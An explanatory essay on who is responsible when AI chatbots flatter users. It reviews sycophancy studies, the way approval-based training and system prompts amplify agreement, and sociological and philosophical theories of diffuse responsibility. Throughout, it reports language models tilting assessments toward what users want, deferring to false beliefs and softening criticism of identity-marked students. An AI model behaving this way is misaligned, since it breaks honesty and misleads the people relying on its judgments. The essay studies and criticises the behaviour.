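# Who answers for flattery and other subtle distortions in AI systems

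## What is a subtle distortion, and who has a hand in it?

People ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to assess things like an essay, a business plan or one side of a quarrel. The assessments often lean toward what the person asking seems to want, which researchers call sycophancy. One company trains the model, others may distribute it or build it into a product, and the user chooses the question, so all of them shape the answer. When a sycophantic answer causes harm, each of them can blame another.

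*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. A user complains that an advisor is overreacting and asks the model to confirm that a paper's introduction is clear enough for a top conference. In one reply, the model agrees that the advisor is probably too cautious and advises against spending much time on revision. In another, the model acknowledges the introduction's strengths but suggests first checking whether it motivates the problem and anticipates reviewers' objections.

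The user has no reason to object to the agreeable reply, which is courteous, answers the question, and says what they hoped to hear. An outsider would probably let it pass too, because some introductions are ready, some advisors are too fussy, and nobody can tell whether this is such a case without seeing the draft. The fault becomes visible only when someone compares the reply with what the model would have written about the same draft if the user had not complained about the advisor.

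Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran that kind of comparison on five assistants of the time in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They asked for comments on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems, then asked again after adding a remark that the user liked, disliked or had written the text. The same text got warmer comments when the user said they liked it or had written it, and colder ones when they said they disliked it.

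A subtle distortion is a systematic tilt in a model's answers that is hard to see in any one answer. The most studied kind is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or shift its assessment toward what they seem to want when what they want should not matter. Other subtle distortions have nothing to do with what the user wants. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) had four older models comment on 600 school essays and varied one sentence about the student. When that sentence mentioned race, a learning disability or an English-learner designation, the models often gave more praise and less substantive criticism of identical work. A teacher who read only one of these comments would see it as encouragement.

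### What sycophancy is not

Sycophancy and factual error overlap but are not the same. A model can get a date wrong without pleasing anyone, and it can flatter a user by listing only the true facts that favour the user's side. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, distinguish sycophancy by its orientation toward affirming the user, which even an accurate answer can have.

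Warmth is harder to separate from sycophancy. Li and colleagues propose a test with three conditions, all of which must hold: the user gives a cue, such as a belief or a hope; the answer moves toward that cue; and in doing so it loses accuracy, scrutiny or a caveat that belonged there. Sympathy for someone who has lost a job meets the first two conditions but not the third, so it is not sycophancy. When three annotators applied the test to 48 items, their agreement was workable but imperfect, at 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

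A model isn't always being sycophantic when it changes its answer. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) judge an update by the support available when the model made it, whether or not the new answer turns out to be right. A revision is justified if the user cites a reliable source, even one that later proves mistaken, but not if the user merely insists, even if the user happens to be correct.

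*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers and sorts the behaviours they describe along two dimensions. The first is whether a model defers to the user's position (a claim or an opinion) or to the user as a person (their abilities or feelings). The second is whether it does so explicitly, by agreeing or praising, or implicitly, through framing, omission or tone. Most of the papers, 44 of them, cover explicit agreement with a checkable mistake, while only one covers implicit deference to the user's competence.

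Ye and colleagues then asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Although 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, individual experts disagreed a good deal about what it is. On average, they rated deference to a position as sycophantic whether it was explicit (1.13) or implicit (1.20). They rated deference to the person as sycophantic when it was explicit (1.15) but close to neutral when it was implicit (0.14). Implicit deference to the person, which specialists were less willing to call sycophancy, is also among the forms that users are least likely to notice. In tests of AI tutors, *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) found that automated graders also disagreed, especially where empathy, hedging, partial concession and correction were mixed.

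How sycophantic a model appears depends on how sycophancy is defined. Ye and colleagues note that Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested on a benchmark that measures whether models give way to factual rebuttals, but as the least sycophantic on one that measures social validation and framing. A company accused of releasing a sycophantic model can therefore cite whichever test its model passed. Ye and colleagues also found that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's published rules for their models clearly cover the implicit forms of sycophancy.

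### How training on approval produces it

The usual explanation begins with human raters, who see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer (the company that trains the language model) uses many such choices to fit a reward model, a second program that scores answers. The gap between two scores predicts how often raters would prefer one answer to the other. The developer then trains the language model to write high-scoring answers without straying too far from how it wrote before.

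Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what this does to agreement. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard name for the procedure.) In the idealised case, training reweights every possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ according to its score $r$:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

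Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives the answer, and $\beta$ measures how hard the developer pushes for high scores. Because the score is in an exponent, a slight preference among raters can become a large one in the model. Suppose a user states a mistaken belief, and raters choose the answer that agrees with it over the one that corrects it 55% of the time. A standard reward model turns this into a score gap of about 0.2. If all agreeing answers score alike, and all correcting ones do too, then training with $\beta = 5$ multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.7. A model that agreed with the mistake 30% of the time would then agree 54% of the time, although no rater did more than lean slightly toward politeness.

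Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia used publicly available reward models to score answers that agreed with the user and answers that corrected the user. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts they tried. On the rest, the correcting answers scored higher, and selecting for high scores there made the model less sycophantic. Training on approval can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy depending on the prompt, and a developer that looks only at an average may miss the prompts where it increases sycophancy.

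How strongly real raters favour agreeable answers is in dispute. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer a rater preferred. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), found a weaker preference in three datasets. Raters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, but only by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the margin was often largest where the user was right.

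Flattery can also come from the rubrics used to grade a model's answers. Developers often have a second model grade answers against a written rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write rubrics for values such as supportiveness, and the one for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." After training on rubrics that stressed 20 such values, a small model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% after training on rubrics that stressed the opposite values. The researchers had picked values likely to show the effect, so the study shows that rubrics can cause flattery but not how common this is.

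Seeking approval may explain only part of sycophancy. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad told four recent models that only a private grader would see their answer, never the user. The models deferred to the user's false belief about as much as before, which suggests that part of sycophancy is a general tendency to accept whatever claims appear in the prompt. Preference training, which 88.7% of the experts surveyed by Ye and colleagues named as the primary cause, now looks like too simple an explanation. This matters for blame because a developer would not solve the problem just by cleaning up its rater data.

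### Following one answer back

Suppose the reply about the advisor came from a writing assistant that a small firm sells to universities. The firm built the assistant on another company's model, which it accesses through a cloud host. The firm is the deployer, the organization that builds a model into its own product and offers that product to users. The host is a platform, a service that distributes a model or gives people access to it. Chat services and app stores are also platforms.

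| Actor | What it can change | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| User | The question, its wording, whether to push back | One answer at a time |
| Deployer | System instructions, information about the user that goes into the prompt, choice of model | Its own instructions and, usually, its customers' conversations |
| Platform | Default settings, memory features, interface, feedback buttons | Complaints and usage across many users; conversations, if it runs the chat service |
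| Developer | Training signal, grading rubrics, tests before release | Training data, reward scores, the model's answers to the same question put in many ways |
| Data raters | Which of two answers wins | A few pairs of answers and the instructions for judging them |

Users contribute to the distortion, mostly without realizing it. Asking a leading question or mentioning who wrote a text can bias the answer, as in experiments by Sharma and colleagues, and a user who sees only the biased answer has nothing to compare it with.

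The deployer has more influence through the system prompt, the standing instructions it places before every conversation. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested one model with several system prompts. On a benchmark of opinion questions, the model sided with the user's stated view 54.8% of the time when told to put accuracy first, 71.7% with no special instructions and 89.5% when told to put agreement first. People who then worked with these versions rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. A deployer that chooses its instructions based on customer satisfaction would therefore tend to reject that version.

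Memory features raise a different difficulty because their effect depends on a model that another company trained. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question and found that inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models. The increase was 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. The users were synthetic, so the figures do not estimate the effect in daily use, but they show that the same feature can barely change one model and greatly change another. The company that added the profile and the company that trained a model so sensitive to it both caused the extra flattery, since neither could have produced it alone.

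The developer can change the most, and it is also best placed to find a distortion, since it can ask the model the same question a thousand times with and without the user's hint. If it also runs the chat service, it can measure how often distortions occur in real conversations. Ye and colleagues cite a study in which Anthropic examined about 38,000 conversations where people sought personal guidance and found sycophancy in 9% of them, and in 25% of those about relationships. Outsiders don't have the logs needed for such a count and have to ask companies, so Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* lists questions to put to them, including what assessment they have made of how flattery and excessive agreement affect people's decisions and well-being.

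Raters' choices feed the training signal, but the developer decides whom to recruit and what to ask them. The Meta study measured the margin in favour of agreeable answers when users had made invalid moral or interpersonal claims. The margin was 23.4 points in a dataset from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between models, and −2.3 points in a dataset that sampled annotators across five countries to capture diverse values.

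One company or person can hold several of these roles. OpenAI, which withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it flattered users too much, is the developer, platform and deployer of ChatGPT. On Chatbot Arena, the user is also the rater. A deployer that retrains an open model on its own data takes over part of the developer's role.

### Four kinds of responsibility

Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome, and everyone in the table has some of it. Moral responsibility means deserving praise or blame for the outcome, which normally requires some knowledge of what one was doing and some control over it. A rater who clicked on the friendlier of two answers has little of either. Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty for it.

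Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, notes that on one established view people can be accountable for things they are not to blame for, such as the acts of a subordinate, a pet or a machine they own. Accountability is also always owed to someone in particular. Lechterman's example is the World Bank, which is closely accountable to the governments that authorize it and hardly at all to the people its decisions affect. A model's developer could likewise answer promptly to the firms that pay for access and owe no explanation to the person with the unfinished introduction.

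Lechterman argues that accountability works only if the parties agree on who owes an account to whom and by what standard, and if the one who owes it can give it. Both conditions are hard to meet for subtle distortions, because experts have not settled the standard and a deployer that never saw the training data cannot explain why the model it rents is so easy to sway.

### Harm that nobody reports

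Someone also has to ask for an account, which is unlikely when a harm is low-salience, meaning that its victims and those who could report it seldom notice it or trace it to its source. Say the user submits the paper and the conference rejects it. The reviewers give their own reasons, the competition was stiff, and the user remembers the chat as helpful, so they may not connect the rejection to the flattery. Other people in a meeting may notice flattery, but an exchange with a chatbot, as Du and colleagues observe, rarely has a live bystander. Some flattery is also pleasant, and people don't usually complain about things they enjoyed. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) links one facet of sycophancy, excitement, with favourable impressions of the model.

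Cumulative harm becomes serious only when many small effects add up, in one person over time or across many people. A student who is told that every draft is ready may gradually stop revising, though no single reply would be the cause. Harm spread across many people is hard to prove. Suppose the writing assistant assesses a million drafts a year, and in one case in a thousand its bias leads to a rejection that another revision would have prevented. That makes a thousand rejections a year, but none of those writers could show that the assistant caused theirs. The firm could estimate the total by rerunning a sample of drafts without the users' hints and tracking what happened to the papers, but its satisfaction scores would give it no reason to try.

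## What is organized irresponsibility?

Organized irresponsibility is sociologists' term for an arrangement of institutions in which actors jointly produce a risk and nobody can hold any of them responsible for it. For example, every company behind the writing assistant could obey the law and do its own job competently, and the flattery would still reach the user. The idea is much older than chatbots and comes from the study of large organizations and air pollution.

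### From hidden power to pollution

*Organised Irresponsibility in the Post-Truth Era* (Galantino, 2022) traces the phrase to *White Collar* (1951), a study of the American middle classes by the sociologist C. Wright Mills. Mills argued that people in pre-capitalist societies knew who had power over them and where that power came from, so they could obey, fear or rebel against someone in particular. He argued that people who deal with large modern organizations can't tell who really has power and tend to feel vague anxiety instead of fear.

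The phrase got its current meaning from the German sociologist Ulrich Beck's *Ecological Politics in an Age of Risk*, published in German in 1988 and in English in 1995. Mills had asked who was in charge, while Beck asked how industry could lawfully poison people without anyone having to answer for it. According to Galantino, Beck linked this political problem to a legal one, because courts can rarely punish damage they cannot trace to a single person or organization.

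### How lawful pollution ends up with no author

Most of the mechanism already appears in an earlier book, *Risk Society* (Beck 1992), which begins with the number of contributors. When farmland becomes contaminated, the farmers who spread the chemicals seem to be at fault, but the chemical industry sold them the products, the authorities licensed the products with scientists' support, and European farm policy pushed farmers to overproduce in order to survive. "Everyone is cause and effect, and thus non-cause," Beck writes. The contamination continues whether or not philosophers settle how much blame a small contributor deserves.

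Under the polluter-pays principle, whoever caused the damage must pay for it, so a claimant first has to identify the polluter. But the air over an industrial region holds smoke from many chimneys, and the illnesses it aggravates have other possible causes. A claimant who must connect one plant to one illness will usually fail, even if the smoke as a whole is plainly making people ill. Beck observes that scientists have good professional reasons to insist on strict proof, because a mistake could damage their reputation. But the stricter they are, the fewer risks are recognized, and the unrecognized ones keep growing.

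Experts also define acceptable limits for toxic substances. A limit may prevent the worst harm, but it permits any amount below it, and a company that stays within it is officially not poisoning anyone. Limits usually cover one substance at a time, but people take in many, and some may strengthen each other's effects. Beck compares the result to a gang of poisoners who each assure the judge that their own dose was below the limit. A substance missing from the list has no limit, so companies can treat it as harmless.

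One of Beck's cases concerns pseudo-croup, an illness that makes small children cough and fight for breath. By 1985, parents across West Germany had formed more than 100 groups to demand cuts in sulfur dioxide, a gas released by burning coal and oil. Investigations had found that children suffered attacks surprisingly often at short-term levels of 200 micrograms per cubic metre of air. German rules allowed 400, four times what the World Health Organization considered acceptable. Beck adds that death rates rose significantly once levels passed 300, which was still within the legal limit.

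The parents discovered that officials applied even this limit only to the average of readings from heavily polluted districts and wooded suburbs. Suppose a station near the factories measures 600 micrograms and one in the suburbs measures 100. The average is 350, which is legal, even though children near the factories breathe air measured at 600. A parent who looks for someone to blame then finds plant operators who kept to their permits, officials who applied the limit, and scientists who call the connection unproven, all of whom can say they did their jobs properly.

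Beck contrasts this with Japan, where judges decided that victims should not lose because rigorous proof was impossible. They accepted a statistical correlation between pollution levels and certain diseases as proof of causation, and some firms had to make enormous payments. Beck doesn't show that the Japanese and German cases were alike in other respects, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the rule. But the Japanese rulings do show that a court can hold firms responsible for this kind of harm without first establishing which firm's pollution made which person ill.

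The same could happen with the writing assistant. Suppose the developer tests its model without a user profile and finds little flattery, the platform checks its memory feature for privacy problems, and the deployer checks that its system prompt keeps customers satisfied. Each is happy with its own results, but nobody has tested the model, the profile and the prompt together, even though Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that profiles can increase agreement and Naveed and Fain found that prompts can too. Implicit forms of sycophancy resemble Beck's unlisted substances, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules do not clearly cover them. The comparison is weaker for limits, because German parents could at least argue about a number and there is no such number for flattery.

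### Who decides what counts as a risk

Beck called the rules behind such outcomes "relations of definition", echoing Marx's "relations of production". They determine what counts as a risk, who must prove it and with what evidence. In a passage Galantino quotes, Beck wrote that under the rules that governed pollution, "both culpability and innocence are provable."

Germany's dying forests show that who comes under suspicion depends on how the problem is defined. As long as people blamed bark beetles, squirrels or the local forestry office, the problem was sloppy forestry. Once they accepted industrial emissions as the cause, suspicion fell on power stations, car makers and neighbouring countries. Beck describes how the accused then turned to their own experts, who disputed the charge and suggested other culprits. A writer who blames strict reviewers for a paper's rejection is like the people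 who blamed bark beetles, and may even be right, but has no way to find out.

In *Risk and Responsibility* (1999), the published version of his 1998 Chorley Lecture, the British sociologist Anthony Giddens asks who should determine how harmful a product is and what level of risk is acceptable, what should count as sufficient proof when experts disagree, and who should decide on compensation and future controls. For sycophancy, the developer answers many of these questions itself. It writes the definition its model must meet, chooses the pre-release tests and, if it runs the chat service, holds the conversations that could serve as evidence against it.

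Giddens distinguishes two kinds of risk to explain why older ways of assigning responsibility struggle here. External risks, such as sickness or unemployment as the founders of the welfare state understood them, strike individuals unexpectedly but occur often enough across a population for insurers to predict them. Manufactured risks come from the progress of science and technology. Past experience offers little guide to them, and experts may disagree about whether they exist. Officials may be accused of scaremongering if they warn of such a risk early and little happens, or of a cover-up if they say nothing and the harm turns out to be real.

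Giddens uses "organized irresponsibility" to describe cases where people and organizations have certainly created a manufactured risk, but nobody holds any of them specifically accountable for it. One remedy he considers is to make firms think through a product's whole life before releasing it. The owners of the Brent Spar, an offshore oil installation, had not done this and never adequately planned how to dispose of it safely.

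### What "organized" adds

Beck calls the irresponsibility "organized" because it follows from the way institutions divide up work and set rules, in a system "where everyone has his own small responsibility." Nobody has to plan the outcome, and the plant manager, the licensing official and the toxicologist need not even know each other. A conspiracy would be easier to deal with, because someone could expose it and name its members. If the arrangement is at fault, replacing the toxicologist with a more conscientious one may change very little.

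Some people can benefit from an arrangement that nobody planned. *Between Marx and Foucault*, a 2018 conference paper, treats organized irresponsibility as a form of power between complete control, where the powerful could not deny responsibility for the overall result, and a lack of control, where they could not act to their own advantage. With partial control, they can act in ways that benefit them and harm others, and escape individual responsibility because the damage emerges only when many such actions interact. In the paper's account, the main beneficiaries are owners and elite workers in finance and other corporations. A company whose users come back because its model flatters them would be in a similar position.

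The idea was applied to finance early on. Galantino reports that Beck, writing after the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, described the global market as an institution so impersonal that it has no responsibilities, even to itself. Galantino, drawing on the sociologist Dean Curran, adds that no part of the market is strong enough to change the overall flow or control its risks, and that nobody can blame any one part for the social damage.

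Curran (2017), in *Risk, Innovation, and Democracy in the Digital Economy*, uses Beck's theory to argue that digital companies present society with accomplished facts, outside democratic control. The examples are changes in how people spend time together and alone, the threat that AI will worsen unemployment and inequality, and the environmental cost of devices that are always on. In a later article, republished by Stuff, Curran compares these companies with banks before 2008. The companies keep most of the benefits and pass the risks on to society, while their systems become more dependent on each other and have fewer backups. The article is about sudden breakdowns, such as the one in 2024 when a faulty CrowdStrike update led to thousands of cancelled flights. Flattery doesn't cause breakdowns like this, so the comparison applies to it only in how the benefits and risks are divided.

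*Artificial Intelligence and/as Risk* (Kusche, 2023) reaches a related view of AI through another German sociologist, Niklas Luhmann. In Luhmann's terms, a possible harm is a risk to those who attribute it to their own decision, and a danger to those who attribute it to something outside them, including other people's decisions. The same harm can therefore be a risk to a developer and a danger to a user. People may protest when someone else's decision endangers them, but only if they can see that decision.

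Kusche argues that expert talk of risk and ethics tends to hide organized irresponsibility. One proposal from 2020 breaks values down into criteria, then indicators, then things an assessor can observe, and uses these to give an AI system an ethics label. Nobody can deduce the right indicator from a value such as fairness, so somebody has to choose one, and that choice is no longer visible once the result is a number or a grade. A sycophancy score can hide the same kind of choice, because it depends on which behaviours somebody decided to count.

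### Does the idea fit flattery?

Organized irresponsibility does not require a disaster. Beck is best known for writing about nuclear accidents and environmental ruin, but his discussion of acceptable limits is about small, permitted doses and what happens when they add up. The same mechanism can therefore apply to something as minor as an overgenerous comment on an essay.

Near the end of his life, Beck extended the theory to a harm that people don't feel. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American electronic surveillance in 2013, Beck wrote in *The Digital Freedom Risk* that the loss of freedom through surveillance "does not hurt" and that this catastrophe would normally happen unnoticed. In the interview *Digital Risk In The Modern Society*, Beck (2014) said that a risk society is about anticipating catastrophe rather than catastrophe itself.

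This answers the objection only in part. Beck still had total surveillance in mind, which is much worse than flattery, and hoped that alarm would move people to act. The parents in the croup case were alarmed every time they heard their child cough. They gathered data, found the flaw in the averages and became, in Beck's words, "small, private alternative experts." Users who enjoy a flattering answer get no such warning. Beck's account of how responsibility disappears therefore fits flattery better than his account of how the public gets it back.

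The phrase could also give decision makers an excuse. A company that released a flattering model might say that "the system" was at fault. Beck rejected this defence, and described people who hide behind the system as acting physically without acting morally or politically. In the 2014 interview, he said that particular people inside the US National Security Agency had decided to collect everyone's data, and that those responsible did not feel accountable. The sociologist Scott Lash reads *Ecological Politics in an Age of Risk* as a proposal to make institutions democratically accountable.

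Galantino discusses two Italian trials that show why it can be worth looking beyond the culprits. In one, which followed a fatal accident at the ThyssenKrupp steelworks in Turin in 2007, the court established serious individual responsibility. Galantino doesn't dispute that, but argues that focusing on dangerous individuals leaves unexamined both everyone else's part and the belief that technology can be fully controlled.

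The other trial followed the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009. A court convicted seven members of an official risk commission of manslaughter, partly for inadequate risk assessment. Italy's supreme court acquitted six of them in 2015. The seventh, a former deputy head of a civil protection department, received a two-year sentence. Galantino points out that nobody held local administrators to account for failing to strengthen vulnerable buildings or prepare residents.

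The worry is still justified where one organization clearly made the decision, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew. Describing that episode as confusion among developer, platform and deployer would understate OpenAI's responsibility. Organized irresponsibility better describes the case of the writing assistant, which several companies helped to make.

The hardest objection to answer is that the idea may be too general to refute. Galantino finds organized irresponsibility both where politicians leave decisions to experts and where they disregard experts and claim to decide everything. Giddens says that a society without effective ways of dealing with it may hold nobody culpable, or may see culprits everywhere, even in a homeowner whose visitor slips on the garden path. If too little blame and too much blame both confirm the theory, it is hard to see what could count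 against it.

The best reply is to define organized irresponsibility more narrowly. Applied to AI, it could mean that several organizations contribute to a distortion, that each follows the rules that apply to it, and that nobody has to answer for the distortion because the rules of proof require a link between one organization and one person's loss. Any of these claims could be false. The narrower definition also leaves out some of what Galantino and Giddens include, such as the politician who openly makes a decision and shrugs off the consequences.

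This narrower claim would be wrong if users or regulators, under existing rules, regularly made particular companies explain, pay for or correct a subtle distortion. A voluntary withdrawal like OpenAI's is weak evidence either way, because a company that can choose whether to respond isn't accountable to anyone. The claim would also be wrong if, in most cases, one company had broken a clear rule and nobody had enforced it, because that is an ordinary failure of enforcement. The best test would be a change in the rules of proof. If courts accepted the kind of statistical evidence that Japanese judges accepted, and developers had to give claimants access to their logs, Beck's account predicts that some companies would have to answer. If none did, the obstacle would be something else, perhaps that the harm is too slight for anyone to pursue.

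## Can responsibility be divided when each contribution is tiny?

Beck explained why nobody has to answer for a harm with many contributors. Moral philosophers have argued for decades about whether anybody should answer for such a harm when no single contribution seems to cause it.

Suppose the three companies behind the writing assistant each tilt its assessments in the user's favour. The developer's training adds a tilt of 4, the platform's memory feature adds 3, and the deployer's system prompt adds 3. Users start making seriously worse decisions when the total exceeds 5, and here it is 10. Real tilts interact and don't add up so neatly, but addition is enough to show the difficulty.

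The natural way to decide whether a company is responsible is to ask whether the harm would have happened without it. Without the developer's 4, the total is still 6. Without either of the 3s, it is 7. The harm happens every time, so each company can truthfully say that it made no difference, even though nobody else was involved. (Courts have worked out their own tests for such cases.)

Timing doesn't settle who is responsible either. If the developer acts first and the platform second, the platform takes the total from 4 to 7 and the deployer adds to a harm that is already under way. Going by timing would put all the blame on the platform only because it came second. The developer's larger contribution doesn't make it more responsible, because any two of the tilts are enough to cause the harm and none is enough alone. Its 4 therefore has the same effect as a 3. Size would matter only if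 the harm kept growing as the total rose above 5.

### Harms too small to feel

The best-known case comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A thousand torturers each have one victim, and each turns a switch on that victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a perceptible difference, but by the end the pain is severe. The torturers then change their method, and each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse. If an act is wrong only when somebody can feel its effect, none of the torturers is now doing wrong.

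Parfit thought this absurd. He argued that an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. He defined the group that does the harm as the smallest group whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently. Any two of the three companies could have prevented the harm, since the third would have added only 3 or 4. Three pairs therefore tie for smallest. Each company belongs to two of them, so the definition gives no company a reason to think itself innocent.

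Parfit's principle applies to people who know that enough others are doing the same thing. The torturers know this, but the companies may not. The platform can't see the developer's reward scores, and the deployer may know little about the profile that the platform inserts. The principle clearly condemns a company that knew about the other tilts. It 
covers a company that didn't know, but could have found out by testing the finished assistant, only if we add a duty to check.

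Shelly Kagan, in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), doubted that harms of this kind exist. He argued that if a victim reports mild pain at the start and agony at the end, some turn of the switch must have changed the report. Nobody knows which turn it will be, so every torturer risks making it, which is a reason not to turn the switch. Julia Nefsky replied in the same year that there may be no such turn, because the boundary between one level of pain and the next can be vague.

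The companies' harm does have a sharp boundary, so Kagan's reasoning ought to work for them. Suppose the developer thinks that each of the other two has a probability $p$ of adding its 3, independently of the other. The developer's 4 decides the outcome only if exactly one of them does, which has a probability of

$$2p(1-p)$$

This risk is 50% when $p$ is 0.5, 18% when $p$ is 0.9, and zero when the developer is certain both will add their tilts. A developer that considers only this risk therefore has a good reason to hold back while it is unsure what its partners will do, but it no longer has one once it knows they all flatter.

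Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Others* (1984) treats the problem as one for lawmakers. His accumulative harms include air pollution from cars, which does harm only when many cars produce it. Feinberg thought nobody could tell which drivers were doing wrong by examining them one at a time. An authority has to decide how much pollution to allow in total and divide the allowance among the polluters. A polluter that then exceeds its share does wrong whatever the others do.

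An authority could divide a total allowance of 5 units of flattery among the three companies as 2, 1.5 and 1.5, or give all 5 to the developer and none to the others. Both divisions would protect users, so the authority would have to choose between them based on fairness and cost. It would also need a unit for measuring flattery, which does not exist.

### Many hands and a learning machine

The political scientist Dennis Thompson called the wider difficulty the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) observed that so many officials contribute to a modern state's decisions that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the whole organization. Thompson argued that both responses distort the idea of responsibility, and preferred to ask whether each official's conduct helped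 cause the outcome and whether they acted voluntarily. A familiar excuse is that somebody else would have done it anyway. The three companies have a numerical version of that excuse, which is a poor one by itself because anyone who offers it admits to having done the act.

Responsibility is often easier to assign when the question is narrower. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, points out that there may be no single person responsible for a massive oil spill, but there may be one responsible for the failure to take the usual safety precautions at the well. Similarly, perhaps nobody caused "worse decisions by students", but a particular manager may have decided to release the memory feature without testing it together with the deployer's prompt. Ignorance is also a weaker excuse than it seems. Thompson expects competent executives to anticipate common patterns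 of fault even if they can't foresee a particular subordinate's mistake, and developers now know that flattery is a common fault in language models.

Even after investigators have found every such failure, the harm may be out of proportion to what any individual did. Thompson proposes appointing overseers who monitor the whole arrangement, make or recommend changes, and take the blame if they neglect these duties. He admits the irony of adding more hands to solve a problem of many hands. In the example, an overseer would be responsible for knowing that the total is 10, which is currently nobody's job.

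The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of divided responsibility to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), which lists it as one of four barriers to accountability. The second is the habit of treating bugs as inevitable. The third is blaming the computer, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet for a shooting. The fourth is ownership without liability, as when a software company claims every right to its product but uses its terms of service to disclaim responsibility for the harm it causes.

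*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues, 2022) argues that machine learning has raised all four barriers to accountability. Companies now build on pre-trained models that are themselves the work of many hands. Developers can also present errors as statistically expected. If a system classifies skin cancers with the promised 94% accuracy, its engineers can treat each missed tumour this way, although people chose to release a system with that error rate. And a company can blame users for misusing a product whose proper use it never made clear.

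The developer could call its contribution a known limitation of language models, the platform could say that the model wrote the answer, and the deployer could point to a warning in its terms. Cooper and colleagues offer one reason to think such excuses can become less convincing. Many computer scientists treated unfair discrimination in their models as a fault to correct when they could have dismissed it as unavoidable, which suggests that what counts as inevitable depends partly on what people are willing to tolerate.

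Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, saw a deeper problem in the machine itself. Responsibility requires knowledge and control. An operating manual normally transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by describing what the machine will do, but a machine that keeps learning may do something no manual describes. In one of Matthias's examples, an elevator that adapts to a building's traffic leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this and nobody else had control, so Matthias thought it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

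This argument fits flattery less well than it fits the elevator. Matthias dismisses statistical predictions because knowing that 97% of elevators work almost perfectly doesn't rule out an error on a particular trip. But with a subtle distortion, someone should answer for the rate itself. A developer can't predict whether the assistant will flatter one particular student, but it can measure how often the assistant flatters students and train it to do so less. The developer therefore has the knowledge of the rate, and the control over it, that Matthias requires. The combined effect of the three tilts is harder for any one company to foresee, but somebody could measure it by testing the finished product.

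Others doubt that there is a single gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide it into gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not create a gap, and that a gap need not be a problem. The four-way division is useful for the three companies because they might owe their users an explanation even if nobody deserves blame.

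### Answering without being at fault

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI produces too many responsible people rather than too few. On this view, people are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that type of harm, even if they weren't careless. Kiener borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver doesn't deserve punishment, but he would disrespect the parents if he said the death had nothing to do with him. He owes them an answer, even if he can only say that he took every care and failed.

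Kiener distinguishes two ways in which several people can cause one outcome. Two assassins may each fire a bullet that would have killed the victim alone, or each fire one that kills only in combination with the other. The three companies' case lies in between, because any two of their tilts are enough to cause the harm but one is not. Each tilt can therefore complete a pair that is enough, so it is hard to deny that each company contributed. Kiener also argues, following Michael Zimmerman, that each person's responsibility does not shrink as more people share it. If all three companies had an obligation to guard against misleading users, each is answerable for the whole harm.

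One alternative is to divide the blame 40%, 30% and 30%, in proportion to the tilts, but this depends on a contested view of causation. Kiener reports an argument by Sara Bernstein that the size of each contribution depends on which theory of causation is used. If causing something means transferring energy to it, or something similar, the developer contributes more than the others. If it means making a difference to whether the outcome happens, each company contributes nothing, and there is nothing to divide. Answerability avoids this difficulty because a company is either answerable or not, although Kiener allows that a larger contribution may create a stronger obligation to answer.

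In *Faultless responsibility*, Floridi (2016) discusses distributed moral actions, which are good or evil outcomes of interactions that are neither good nor evil in themselves. He proposes assigning full responsibility by default to every agent that was causally relevant, whatever it intended. An agent can overturn the default by giving reasons why it should not apply. Floridi borrows partly from strict liability, which makes people legally liable without proof of fault, and partly from back propagation, which trains a neural network by passing its error back through its layers. He aims less to judge anyone's character than to make the whole network of agents behave better.

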